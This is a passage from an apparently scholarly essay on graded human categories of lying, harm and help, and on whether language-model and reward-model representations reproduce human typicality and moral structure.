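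| A guest praises a dismal party, not expecting the hostess to believe it | yes | yes | no | 4.70 | 5.25 |
| A man with a ticket for a match calls in sick, and turns out to have food poisoning | no | yes | no | 4.61 | 1.63 |
| A boy hides his destination by naming a shop he wrongly thinks is on the way | yes | no | yes | 3.66 | 5.05 |
| A woman who saw her ex-boyfriend last night is asked if she has seen him, and replies truthfully that he has been ill for two weeks | no | no | yes | 3.48 | 3.22 |
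| A nurse mixes up two charts and names the wrong operation | yes | no | no | 2.97 | 4.59 |
| A player says truthfully who moved a piece | no | no | no | 1.06 | 1.24 |

The English averages come from Coleman and Kay. They compared every pair of stories in which one story had all the elements of the other plus at least one more. According to the passage quoted by hellog (2016), a blog on the history of English, all nineteen comparisons came out as predicted, eighteen of them significantly. Coleman and Kay also concluded that the speaker's disbelief matters most, then the intent to deceive, and actual falsity least.

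Among English speakers, the four stories in which the speaker believes the statement is false score 2.6 points higher on average than the other four. The difference is 1.5 points for intent to deceive and 1.0 for actual falsity. Adding these three effects reproduces each of the eight story averages to within half a point. So a linear score also fits Coleman and Kay's results fairly well, although they presented "lie" as a prototype concept.

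The woman's answer about her ex-boyfriend has the same structure as the used-car seller's. Her answer scored 3.48, slightly closer to "not a lie" than to "lie".

Adha's 102 Indonesian participants gave the intent to deceive about the same weight as English speakers did, 1.4 points, but reversed the relative weights of the other two elements. Falsity was worth 3.1 points and the speaker's disbelief only 0.7. They rated the nurse's honest mistake as more of a lie than the girl's pretence of illness. The English and Indonesian averages have a rank correlation of 0.62 over all eight stories, but this comes almost entirely from the cake story and the truthful player, which nobody disputes. Without those two, the correlation is 0.09. A reward or preference model could reach a similar overall correlation in the same way.

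Some of this difference may come from how participants read the stories. Several of Adha's participants said that the nurse had pretended to know the answer, or mentioned the danger to the patient, and neither is among the three elements. The story of the man with the ticket is ambiguous in any language, because Coleman and Kay treated him as not meaning to deceive, but a reader could easily think that he does.

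In Adha's dissertation comparing four groups, Chinese speakers, like Indonesians, gave falsity the most weight, while Hungarians and Russians put disbelief first, as Arabic and Spanish speakers had in earlier replications. Strichartz and Burton (1990) showed puppet plays to children and adults. Preschoolers and first graders judged whether a statement was a lie by whether it was true, whereas adults gave more weight to what the speaker believed. The linguist Bert Peeters, in a 2018 article summarised on the website NSM Approach, calls it a myth that lying is a universal category, and notes that even some European languages differ in what their nearest word for "lie" covers.

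An average near the middle of the scale can also hide disagreement. Of the 68 people who judged the English story of the girl, 50 said she lied, 14 said she did not and 4 couldn't say. Her average of 5.16 combines these opposing answers, so it does not mean that most people found her a moderately good example of a liar. The confidence question asks what other people would say, so a participant who was personally certain but expected others to disagree would have given a middling score.

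### Whether a lie has to be false

Whether the girl who turned out to be ill lied also depends on the definition of lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* reports that no definition is universally accepted. The most widely accepted one requires that the speaker does not believe the statement and intends someone else to believe it. The girl lied under this definition, but only tried to lie under one that also requires the statement to be false. Under a prototype account, her statement is an imperfect example of a lie either way, since, as Turri and Turri describe that account, no particular feature is necessary.

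Turri and Turri argued in *The Truth about Lying* (2015) that people do require a lie to be false. In their story, federal agents ask Jacob where his friend Mary is. Jacob thinks she is at her brother's house, so he says she is at the grocery store, where she happens to be. Even so, 78% of participants treated this as lying when asked a yes-or-no question, compared with 8% when Jacob tried to tell the truth and was wrong. The 170 participants were divided between these two versions, and it made no difference whether they were asked about lying or about telling the truth.

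These figures support the usual definition, but Turri and Turri suspected that participants were describing how things looked to Jacob, or were using the word "lie" to express disapproval. They gave 167 new participants more answers to choose from. Of those who read about the accidentally true statement, 88% said Jacob had tried to tell a lie but failed, and only 2 of 41 said he had succeeded. In a further experiment with 80 people, 10% said he "actually did lie" when his statement was true, compared with 90% when it was false.

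In *Lying despite telling the truth*, Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann replied that the new options had changed the question. Someone who thinks that saying what you believe is false is enough for lying has no natural use for the phrase "failed to tell a lie", and may take it to mean that Jacob failed to say something false. When the researchers added "although what he said turned out to be true" to the option that he lied, and a matching "because" clause to the other option, 72% chose "lied" in one version and 81% in another. They also tested similar options with a case in which a man makes a promise and later breaks it. Most participants said he had tried to make a promise but failed, although he plainly had made one.

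The promise result is strong evidence that the extra options distort people's answers, which makes it more likely that most English speakers think someone has lied when they say something they believe is false but that happens to be true. But roughly a fifth to a quarter disagree even under the simple wording, and they may be applying a different definition instead of being unsure about a shared one. People can also give graded ratings for a concept that has a definition, as they do for even numbers. The immediate problem for a learned judge is that the share of people who answer "lied" about the same story ranges from 5% to 81% depending on the options offered. A researcher who prompts a model with one wording and takes the human figures from another could find a large mismatch unrelated to how the model represents lying.

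### Misleading truths and white lies

Philosophers and linguists also disagree about whether statements like the car seller's are lies. They convey something false without stating it, which is called a false implicature. The linguist Jörg Meibauer counts deliberately false implicatures as lies, while the philosopher Jennifer Saul calls them merely misleading. Weissman and Terkourafi (2018), in *Are false implicatures lies?*, put the question to 60 native English speakers in the United States. They wrote fifteen short dialogues, each with three backgrounds. One background made the speaker's remark truthful, another made it a plain lie, and the third made the words true but what they suggested false. In one dialogue, Alex reports that Sarah, in a rage, "picked up a hammer and broke a statue". In the misleading version, she picked up a hammer but broke the statue by kicking it over.

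Each participant saw one version of every dialogue and rated it from 1 (definitely not a lie) to 7 (definitely a lie). Excluding one dialogue that depended on sarcasm, the truthful versions averaged 1.41, the misleading ones 3.01 and the lies 6.18. Ratings of the misleading versions varied most from one dialogue to another. Three of the fourteen were statistically indistinguishable from lies and eight from truths. The other three, including the hammer remark, differed from both.

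One of the three cases that counted as lies involved a number. Someone who owns five cars and says he owns two has said something true if "two" means at least two, but most listeners would take it to mean exactly two. Weissman and Terkourafi mention doubts about whether such cases are hints. If they aren't hints, the participants were calling false statements lies, and the results would fit Saul's view better than one would think from the average of 3.01.

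One of the eight dialogues that resembled truths came from Coleman and Kay's story about the ex-boyfriend, which their participants had placed near the middle of the scale. In the newer study, ratings of its misleading version differed reliably from those of the plain lie but not from those of the truthful version. With only about twenty ratings per version, the study could have missed a modest difference. Even so, a judge that does not classify the car seller's answer as a lie would be consistent with these human ratings.

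These experiments asked whether the speaker lied, and many people who say that the seller did not lie would presumably still call him dishonest. Developers usually want a reward model to be sensitive to honesty, which is a broader concept than lying. The human figures for "lie" are therefore a poor guide to where such a model should place misleading truths.

Cooney found a smoother pattern with another kind of indirect deception, deceptive presuppositions. A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. For example, "my brother is ill" presupposes that the speaker has a brother. English speakers rated the extent to which deceptive presuppositions were lies, and the weaker the presupposition, the less they considered it a lie. The ratings formed a continuous gradient, which Cooney takes as support for a prototype account.

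A white lie is the opposite case from the seller's answer, because the speaker says something false but means well. In the party story, the guest does not even expect the hostess to believe him. Both English and Indonesian speakers rated his statement above the middle of the scale, but well below the denial about the cake. Some of Adha's participants called it a lie and defended it as good manners in the same comment. What counts as a lie may also vary between cultures. Adha cites Hardin's research in Ecuador on people who give a stranger directions without knowing the way, so as not to seem unhelpful, and reports that Ecuadorians see this as a white lie. According to Weissman and Terkourafi, however, Hardin found that Ecuadorians considered behaviour that English speakers regarded as a lie to be merely polite, and not a lie at all. To handle such cases, a judge needs to represent blame separately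 from whether a statement is a lie, because a clear lie can deserve little blame.

### Harm as a template for wrongdoing

Research on harm has mostly asked what people consider morally wrong, not what they call harmful. Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein argue that the two are closely connected. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2018), they propose that people judge an act by comparing it with a template in which an agent intentionally damages a vulnerable patient, the one acted on. An adult beating a small child matches the template very well. An accidental injury or an insult between equals matches it less well. On this account, people condemn an act more strongly the more harmful it seems, the more negative feeling it provokes, and the more clearly it breaks a norm.

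Gray and Schein argue that people perceive harm by degrees, so in their theory wrongdoing has much the same graded structure that Rosch found in the category "bird". They also propose that when an act seems wrong but has no obvious victim, people tend to see one anyway. In *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (2014), Gray, Schein and Ward reported five studies in which supposedly harmless offences brought victims and suffering to mind. Participants saw more victims when they had to answer quickly, which suggests that they were not inventing harm afterwards to justify a verdict.

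The main opponents are Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others who defend moral foundations theory. They hold that harm is one of several distinct moral concerns, along with fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Important evidence came from a 1993 study in which Haidt, Koller and Dias told 360 adults and children in Brazil and the United States about offensive but victimless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Students at elite universities mostly treated these acts as matters of convention or taste. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, condemned them morally, and their emotional reactions predicted their condemnation better than their views on whether anyone was harmed did.

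Gray and Keeney replied in 2015 that researchers' examples of impure acts tend to be stranger and less serious than their examples of harmful ones. If so, an apparent difference between purity and harm could be a difference between odd and familiar acts. This is a fair criticism of the scenarios, but it doesn't explain why social groups reacted so differently to the same stories. Gray and Schein's argument also risks circularity. If condemning an act makes people perceive harm in it, finding perceived harm wherever there is condemnation doesn't show that people perceived the harm before they condemned the act.

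The dispute affects what "harmful" labels measure. If disapproval leads people to see harm, two annotators who agree on every physical consequence of a text could still label it differently because they disapprove of different things. A judge trained on their labels would learn a mixture of consequences and disapproval. On the pluralist view, a judge that tracked only injury and suffering might represent harm well but would miss much of what people condemn.

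None of this research includes typicality norms for "harm" comparable to Rosch's for furniture. The closest are ratings that Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) collected to prepare an experiment in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. They wrote 381 short proposals for research on human volunteers and had 361 US residents rate subsets of them from 1 (the study should definitely not go ahead) to 7 (it definitely should). Asking people to list cities they would like to visit counted as clearly ethical, and making people lick frozen human faeces counted as clearly unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. The ratings measure whether people thought a study should be allowed, which depends on deception and disgust as well as harm.

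### Help

No experiment appears to have studied "help" the way Coleman and Kay studied "lie", by listing possible elements, combining them in stories and measuring how much each contributes to people's judgments.

Some related findings suggest that "help" is not simply the opposite of "harm". In a 2003 experiment, Joshua Knobe told people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a plan purely for profit, knowing that it will also affect the environment. When the plan would harm the environment, 82% said that he harmed it intentionally. When it would help the environment, only 23% said that he helped it intentionally, although his attitude was the same in both versions. Participants judged intention, not how good an example of helping or harming the plan was. But intention is part of Gray and Schein's template for harm, and the result suggests that people may require more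 evidence of it before they call help intentional.

A study of help would need to consider at least three elements: whether the person meant to help, whether the other person ended up better off, and whether they wanted the help. A case can have some of these without the others. For example, someone who secretly mows a neighbour's lawn may mean well but destroy a meadow that the neighbour was growing on purpose. People might call this help that went wrong, or not help at all. Which they choose matters for reward models, because a confident and detailed answer to a question the user did not ask is a similar case. Until someone collects such judgments, we can check whether a reward model's gradient of helpfulness matches people's only against preferences, which also reflect many things other than helpfulness.

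### Disagreement between people and within one person

The best data on boundaries concern everyday objects, like the bookends that McCloskey and Glucksberg's students disagreed about. *Nature of Categories*, a chapter in an open textbook, describes similar results from James Hampton. His participants narrowly accepted sinks as kitchen utensils and seaweed as a vegetable, but narrowly rejected sponges as utensils and tomatoes as vegetables. He found no obvious break between members and non-members.

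Hampton points out that if 60% of people say that chess is a sport, this could have two explanations. Each person might be unsure and say yes with a probability of 0.6, or 60% might firmly believe it and 40% firmly deny it. Asking the same people again can separate these possibilities. If everyone answered at random with a 0.6 probability of saying yes, 48% (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) would change their answer the second time, whereas nobody would if everyone had a fixed view. McCloskey and Glucksberg found that 22% of answers changed for intermediate items, which is between these extremes. The comparison is rough because the items did not all split 60 to 40, but it is consistent with Hampton's conclusion that both explanations are partly true.

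None of the experiments on lying described above retested the same people weeks later, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement about the ex-boyfriend story reflects uncertainty and how much reflects settled differences of opinion. This matters for a learned judge because a score halfway between "lie" and "not a lie" reasonably summarizes the views of undecided people, but matches nobody's opinion if people are split into two confident groups.

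Hampton also discusses what shape the membership curve should have. Many formulas, including the sigmoid that classifiers use, approach 0 and 1 without reaching them. This would make a mountain furniture to some tiny degree, since it is at least a physical object, and people would surely object. He offers a curve that does reach the ends. Let S be an item's similarity to the category, and let the borderline region run from L to H. Membership M is 0 below L and 1 above H. In between,

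M = 2 × [(S − L) / (H − L)]² in the lower half of the region, and

M = 1 − 2 × [(H − S) / (H − L)]² in the upper half.

If the region runs from 40 to 60, an item at 45 has a membership of 0.125, one at 50 has 0.5 and one at 55 has 0.875. Hampton doesn't claim that anyone could find the exact values of L and H, which are themselves vague.

A single curve of this kind suggests that people have one cut-off, which shifts from time to time. People seem to classify colours this way. Hampton and two colleagues asked people to classify pairs of colours near the boundary between blue and purple. Someone who calls the more purple of two shades "blue" should also call the bluer one "blue", and people broke this rule only 8 times in nearly 6,000 trials. For ordinary categories such as fruit, however, Hampton found that accepting one borderline item made people essentially no more likely to accept another.

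Value concepts are probably more like fruit than like colour, because cases can be borderline for different reasons. Someone who becomes stricter about misleading truths might not become stricter about white lies. If so, moving a judge's cut-off up or down would not fully reproduce the variation among people. The judge would need to predict disagreement separately for different kinds of case.

Typicality ratings have their own distortions. Hampton's *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* reanalysed McCloskey and Glucksberg's data and found systematic departures from the S-shaped curve. The ratings depended partly on how familiar an item was and on associations unrelated to its category membership. An unfamiliar kind of lie might therefore get a low typicality rating even though everyone agrees that it is a lie.

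### Boundaries that move

Levari and colleagues tested whether people's boundary between ethical and unethical research stays fixed. They had 84 Harvard students act as ethics reviewers and approve or reject 240 research proposals, one at a time. For half of the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the rest, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, this group became more likely to reject ambiguous ones. The group with a constant share did not change.

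Simpler versions of the task gave the same result. Students who saw fewer and fewer blue dots began to call purplish dots blue, and students who saw fewer threatening faces began to call milder faces threatening. The shift reversed when blue dots became more common. Warning people about the change in frequency did not prevent the shift. In another version, the researchers asked some participants to judge consistently and offered $10 to the five most consistent. This group shifted less than participants without these instructions, but still shifted.

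The students may have changed how they used the two response keys without changing their concept of what is unethical. The experiments do not fully separate these possibilities, although the warning and the payment would have had a larger effect if people were only trying to keep their answers balanced. The difference hardly matters to anyone who trains a judge on the answers, because the recorded boundary moves either way.

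The same thing could plausibly happen to annotators. As a developer's models improve, annotators see fewer clearly harmful responses, and if they behave like the students, they will start to mark milder ones as harmful. Labels collected a year apart would then reflect different boundaries for harm, even with the same annotators and instructions. Levari and colleagues did not test annotators, and those with detailed guidelines may be more consistent than students with none.

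Changes over decades have been larger. In *Concept Creep* (2016), the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that psychologists have expanded each of six concepts (abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice) to cover new kinds of case and milder ones. Bullying, for example, once referred mainly to repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. It now also covers conduct at work and online, often with looser requirements about repetition and intent. Haslam attributes the trend mainly to a growing sensitivity to harm. His evidence is a history of psychologists' definitions, so it does not measure how far ordinary speakers' use of these words has changed. Levari and colleagues suggest that concepts may have expanded partly because serious cases became rarer, but an experiment lasting under an hour cannot show that this caused a change over fifty years.

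### A date and a population

These findings show that borderline cases have no single human answer. The share of people who say yes depends on whom researchers ask, when, in what words and after which other cases. For example, an honest mistake by a nurse scored 2.97 among Americans in 1981 and 4.59 among Indonesians around 2020. A judge that agreed with one group would disagree with the other, and that disagreement would not show that it had failed to learn the concept. A useful comparison between a judge and humans would therefore report the judge's error against a named population, alongside the difference between that population and others.

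One could reply that these classifications shift only in borderline cases. In the experiments of Levari and colleagues, the curves for early and late trials differ for ambiguous cases and nearly coincide at both ends of the range. McCloskey and Glucksberg's participants rarely changed their minds about clear items. Denying that one ate the cake is a lie in both columns of the table, with scores of 6.96 and 6.89. A judge that ranked this denial as more honest than a plain truth would be wrong by any population's standards.

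The reply is largely right, but clear cases are somewhat less stable than the data suggest. Following Coleman and Kay's procedure, Adha excluded the 18 of 120 participants who gave the wrong answer about the cake or the truthful player. Some of them had probably not read the stories, but excluding them all partly guaranteed the near-perfect agreement among those who remained. Levari and colleagues likewise selected the proposals on which their raters disagreed least, even within the ambiguous group, so the students never saw the most divisive ones.

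Clear members of a concept also seem to be more stable than clear non-members. When a concept expands as Haslam describes, the old central cases stay inside it, so beating a weaker child every day is still bullying. Cases that were once clearly outside, such as a single cruel message between adults, can become borderline or come to count as members. A test made up only of flat lies and severe injuries should therefore remain valid for a long time and in many places, but it would not show where the judge places the boundary.

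## Typicality inside language models, from everyday categories to moral ones

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, so preference training adjusts a network that already groups robins with sparrows and, presumably, fibs with frauds. If the structure of these categories resembles that of people's categories, a modest number of comparisons might train the scoring head to grade honesty much as people do. Otherwise, the head has to score responses using whatever distinctions the network already makes.

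Researchers can examine this structure without asking the model questions. A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and each layer of the network turns that list into a new one. Comparing these lists shows which words or sentences the network represents similarly.

### Birds and furniture

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, made this comparison using ratings from the original psychology experiments. They digitised human judgments of 1,049 items in 34 categories, with 552 items from Rosch's 1975 lists, 449 from McCloskey and Glucksberg, and 48 from an earlier study by Rosch. They then extracted embeddings from more than 40 language models, most with between 300 million and 72 billion parameters. They could not include GPT-5 or Claude because the developers do not release those models' embeddings.

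They first tested whether the embeddings fall into human categories. They used k-means, a standard algorithm, to sort the items into as many clusters as there were human categories, using only the distances between embeddings. They measured the match with adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. Embeddings from the input layer averaged about 0.45, and those from the best layer of each model about 0.55. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, a 2018 Google model with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. However, the appendix breaks the input-layer scores down by dataset and lists none above 0.29, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.45. The general finding that models partly recover human categories is therefore more reliable than any single figure.

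The second test was about typicality. For each item, Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between its embedding and the embedding of the category name:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the embeddings had the same structure as human typicality ratings, "robin" would be closer to "bird" than "penguin" would. The table shows the rank correlations between these similarities and the human ratings for selected models. The first three numeric columns use the input layer, and the last uses the layer that best separated the categories.

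| Model | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg | Rosch 1975, best separating layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder (learned from captions and images) | 0.527 | 0.315 | 0.286 | 0.055 |
| Word2Vec (one fixed embedding per word) | 0.442 | 0.349 | 0.437 | 0.349 |
| BERT-large (encoder) | 0.378 | 0.275 | 0.250 | 0.148 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion (decoder) | 0.280 | 0.135 | 0.199 | 0.110 |
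| Llama 3, 70 billion (decoder) | 0.148 | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.023 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion (decoder) | 0.035 | 0.105 | 0.084 | 0.079 |
| Phi-2, 2.8 billion (decoder) | −0.056 | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.142 |

Most chatbots are decoders, models that read from left to right and predict the next word, and so are most of the reward models built from them. The decoders' correlations with people's rankings are mostly below 0.2, and a correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in those rankings. Noise in the human data can't explain correlations this low, since the two halves of Rosch's 1975 participants agreed almost perfectly.

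Shani and colleagues also report a trade-off in which the layers that best separate categories are the worst at preserving typicality. The figures for CLIP and BERT fit this pattern. The evidence from decoders is weaker, because most of them had little typicality structure to lose, and the correlation for Phi-2 was higher in the layer that best separated categories than at the input.

### What cosine similarity can miss

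These low correlations may reflect the measure used rather than a lack of typicality information in the embeddings. Cosine similarity uses every number in an embedding, including those unrelated to the category. Suppose each word had just two numbers, one for how bird-like the thing is and one for how often the word appears in children's stories. Let "bird" be (3, 1), "robin" (3, 4) and "penguin" (2, 1). The first number ranks the robin above the penguin, as people do. But the cosine similarity to "bird" is 0.82 for the robin and 0.99 for the penguin, because the robin's second number is so high. A scoring head that had learned to use only the first number would still recover the typicality ranking.

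A positive correlation could also make the model seem to have learned more about birds than it has. If embeddings partly reflect how common a word is, "robin" could be close to "bird" just because both words are common.

The input layer also puts decoders at a disadvantage. Many models split unusual words into pieces, and Shani and colleagues averaged the embeddings of those pieces. The Llama and Qwen models split each item into about 2.2 pieces on average, compared with 1.65 for BERT. A piece of a word may mean little until later layers have combined it with its neighbours. But Shani and colleagues found that the number of pieces did not predict their results, and that encoders still did better on categories among models with matched training data. Splitting therefore probably does not fully explain the difference between encoders and decoders.

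It is also unclear what the correlations measure, because the main text describes comparing each item with the category's name, while the captions of the detailed tables describe comparing it with the centre of a cluster of items. An embedding of the word "furniture" reflects how people use that word, which may differ from how they use the words for tables and chairs. The centre of the furniture items is closer to what psychologists mean by a prototype.

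The clearest sign that cosine similarity misses some information about typicality comes from asking a model for ratings directly. As described earlier, GPT-4o-mini's typicality ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.69 with English norms. The comparison is loose because the model and test items were different. Still, at least one language model can express information about typicality in its answers, and at least one of the models in the table probably can too.

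Shani and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that language models compress concepts efficiently while people preserve more meaning. They score any way of dividing items into clusters by

L = complexity + β × distortion,

where complexity is the number of bits of information that an item's cluster gives about which item it is, distortion is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its cluster, and β is a weight, set to 1. Lower scores are better, and clusters derived from the models scored lower than human categories. But this result was close to guaranteed. K-means chooses clusters precisely to reduce distances to their centres, whereas people never saw the embeddings and had no reason to choose categories that are compact in them. The scores also had no significant relationship with how well 13 models did on a general knowledge test. Low typicality correlations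 therefore don't show that a model has thrown the information away.

Their measurements over the course of training are more useful for understanding what a reward model inherits. The developers of OLMo-7B published versions of the model saved throughout its training. Across these versions, agreement with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps and improved only gradually afterwards. Broad categories were in place well before anyone would have built a reward model from OLMo-7B.

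### Concepts drawn out by demonstrations

Other researchers have obtained much more human-like results from decoders by giving the model a task. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models to supply the word that matches a description. Each prompt showed example descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the matching word, and ended with a new description and an arrow. With 24 examples, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters gave the right word 89% of the time, up from 80% with one. The researchers recorded the network's activations (the numbers it computes internally) at the final arrow and treated them as its representation of the concept.

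This avoids some problems with single words. The description makes clear whether "bat" means the animal or the sports equipment, and the network has processed a whole phrase before the researchers record anything. The results were also stable, since the pattern of similarities among concepts after 24 demonstrations correlated at 0.97 with the pattern after 120.

Xu and colleagues then sorted 962 concepts, such as animals and foods, into 23 categories in two ways. The prototype method leaves out one concept, averages the representations of the remaining members of each category, and assigns the concept to the category with the closest average. It was right 90.9% of the time. The exemplar method sums the concept's similarities to each category's members, as in the generalized context model, then divides by the number of members so that large categories have no advantage. It was right 87.5%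 of the time. The constant c, which sets how fast similarity falls with distance, worked best at 100. At that value, a member at a distance of 0.10 counts about 148 times as much as one at 0.15, so a few close neighbours largely decide the result.

The prototype method's small advantage does not show that the network stores prototypes. The researchers applied both methods to the same representations, and the averages would work well for any categories that form compact, well-separated groups. A reward model built from this network could use either kind of information.

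An accuracy of 91% is consistent with the cluster agreement of about 0.55 because k-means has the harder task. It has to find the categories without labels, while both of these methods classify each concept using the labels of all the others. Xu and colleagues also left out every concept that belonged to more than one category. This is reasonable in a test with one right answer per concept, but it removes many of the cases that people would find borderline. The 91% therefore reflects category membership in fairly clear cases, not typicality.

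A third experiment comes closer to testing a gradient. It used human ratings for 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals rated for size. The researchers gave the model the two extremes, such as a whale and an ant, as demonstrations and subtracted one representation from the other to get a direction for size. They then measured how far along this direction each animal lay. The median correlation with human ratings was 0.82, and 0.80 without the two extremes.

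The ideal model of Voorspoels and colleagues uses this same calculation, and so does a reward model's scoring head, apart from a constant. So a decoder can contain a detailed gradient within a category, and a linear readout can find it if someone specifies which gradient to look for. Typicality has no pair of extremes as obvious as whale and ant, and Xu and colleagues did not test it. Applying their method to Rosch's lists would show whether the weak typicality correlations come from the models or from cosine similarity.

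They caution that a language model does not necessarily use these representations when it generates ordinary text. This matters for reward models because a reward model usually computes its score from the network's activations at the end of a response, without two dozen demonstrations to prompt a well-organised representation of the concept. The inherited structure might be available and still have little effect on the score.

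### Prototype theory applied to moral concepts

In two 2026 studies, Lingyu Li and several co-authors applied prototype theory to moral concepts rather than everyday categories such as birds and furniture. The earlier study, *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* (Li, Teng and Wang, 2026), constructed about 251,000 "moral vectors" from Social-Chemistry-101, a public collection of everyday social rules with human annotations. These vectors follow the prototype account and serve as the human standard.

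The researchers compared this standard with the internal representations of 23 language models. The models did not properly separate opposed moral categories or reproduce the finer gradient from typical to atypical cases within a category. Larger models, different architectures and explicit alignment training did not fix either problem. In the second study, *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) also cover 23 models and describe human moral categorisation as "weakly preserved" in them.

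Weak preservation concerns how a network arranges cases internally, and the network may still be able to distinguish right from wrong. A model might classify a flat lie as dishonest and full disclosure as honest every time, but represent the two as very similar because both are statements about used cars. "Moral indifference" in the earlier title is therefore a little misleading, because it suggests an attitude, or at least behaviour that ignores morality, while the evidence concerns distances between representations.

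In the earlier study, Li and colleagues also tried to repair the structure of one model, Qwen3-8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. This let them pick out features with a single moral meaning and rearrange the relationships between them to match the human vectors. The modified model won 75% of pairwise comparisons on Flames, a benchmark of adversarial prompts. That is a substantial improvement for a change to internal structure, but a win rate doesn't measure how much better the winning answers were.

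### Training answers or training representations

The later study's experiment is more informative because it compares two kinds of training on the same 251,334 moral annotations. In standard training, Li and colleagues trained models to give the intended moral judgments in their responses. In the alternative, which they call representational similarity optimization, they aligned the models' internal representations with the categorisation in people's judgments, without training the models on any particular response.

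The car seller's answer illustrates the difference between response training and representation training. Suppose people treat his misleading truth as fairly similar to a flat lie and less similar to full disclosure, while a network represents it as almost identical to full disclosure because both statements are true. Response training would reward the network for answering "dishonest" when asked about the seller. The network could learn to do this from a few telltale words without changing its representations of the three statements. Representation training would move its representation of the misleading truth away from full disclosure and towards the lie.

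Response training taught the models the intended judgments, but their internal categorisation stayed largely the same, and they became more vulnerable to adversarial prompts, which put a harmful request in an unfamiliar form. Representation training improved explicit moral judgments less, but it made models consistently more robust across model sizes, benchmarks and kinds of attack.

Both groups of models used the same annotations, so better moral data can't explain why one group was more robust. It is still unclear which part of the new structure helped. Representation training aimed to separate opposed categories and to restore typicality within each one, and the separation alone might have been enough. Training a third group of models on targets that keep the categories apart but shuffle typicality within them would test this. If these models were just as robust, the human typicality gradient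 would not be responsible.

The result also suggests a prediction about reward models. Ordinary preference training resembles response training, since it corrects which response in a pair the model scores higher but doesn't directly train how the network arranges the responses internally. If the finding carries over, a reward model could learn to predict annotators' choices very well while keeping roughly the moral structure of the language model it was built from. Its errors would then occur mainly on responses that express a familiar wrong in an unfamiliar way. Li and colleagues ran their tests on language models, so this prediction still needs to be tested on reward models.

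### Separate directions for separate moral concerns

Studies that look for moral foundations in language models have reached more optimistic conclusions. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, examined fourteen models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They began with short scenarios about each of the five concerns in moral foundations theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (or purity). They used a language model to help expand a published set to about 200 scenarios per concern, and people then checked the scenarios. For comparison, they also wrote scenarios in which someone breaks a social convention rather than a moral rule.

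To find a direction for care, for example, they averaged the network's activations over the care scenarios, subtracted the average over comparison scenarios, and scaled the result to length 1. They then took Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern and calculated how far each post lay along this direction. If the direction represents care, posts labelled "care" should score higher than the others.

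Posts labelled with a moral concern tended to score higher than comparison posts in all seven models that had not yet gone through instruction training, and for all five concerns. Yu and colleagues measured the separation as the average distance one group's scores would have to shift to match the other's, in standard deviations. It ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen labelled post would outscore a random comparison post about 69% of the time at a separation of 0.71 and about 55% of the time at 0.16, where chance is 50%. The directions clearly carry information about moral content, but the two groups overlap heavily even in the best case.

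The separation probably looks better here than it would in ordinary use, because the researchers reported the layer with the largest separation for each model and moral concern. They also kept only posts with a single label that annotators had given with high confidence, which excluded borderline posts and posts that raise two concerns. Their claim that the models encode moral concepts in a way "isomorphic to human judgment" goes well beyond agreement on clear labels.

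Their evidence that the directions affect behaviour is stronger. They added multiples of each direction to the network's activations while it answered a questionnaire about moral values. Adding more of a direction raised the model's endorsement of the corresponding concern, and subtracting it lowered endorsement. The relationship was nearly linear for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern. They had chosen the layer with the best response, which favours this result, but such a regular pattern is unlikely to be accidental. Other work has found that activations in the middle layers of several mid-sized models predict how wrong people judge acts to be. Because these ratings are graded, predicting them comes closer to testing for human-like structure than comparing labels does.

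Later training changed the directions differently across models. Instruction training increased the separation for care by 0.35 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model but reduced the separation for all five concerns in the smallest Qwen model. This is compatible with the finding by Li and colleagues that poor categorisation persists through alignment. Alignment training can change moral representations without bringing them closer to people's. Reward models built from starting models of similar size may therefore begin with quite different moral features.

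Yu and colleagues also interpret their separate directions as support for moral pluralism over the view that all moral judgment comes down to harm. This inference is weak because the averages of five groups of scenarios that differ in content will generally point in five directions, even if the groups are five kinds of injury. Gray and Schein could accept that betrayal and physical cruelty have different representations and still hold that people condemn both for the harm they perceive.

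*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found more mixed results. The study trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns a direction in the network's activations, for each of the five concerns and for a sixth, liberty. The average cosine between two of these directions was 0.26, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. The directions were distinct, but they had more in common than the directions for a matched set of non-moral concepts. If every pair had a cosine of exactly 0.26, the component shared by all six directions would account for about 38% of their combined squared length.

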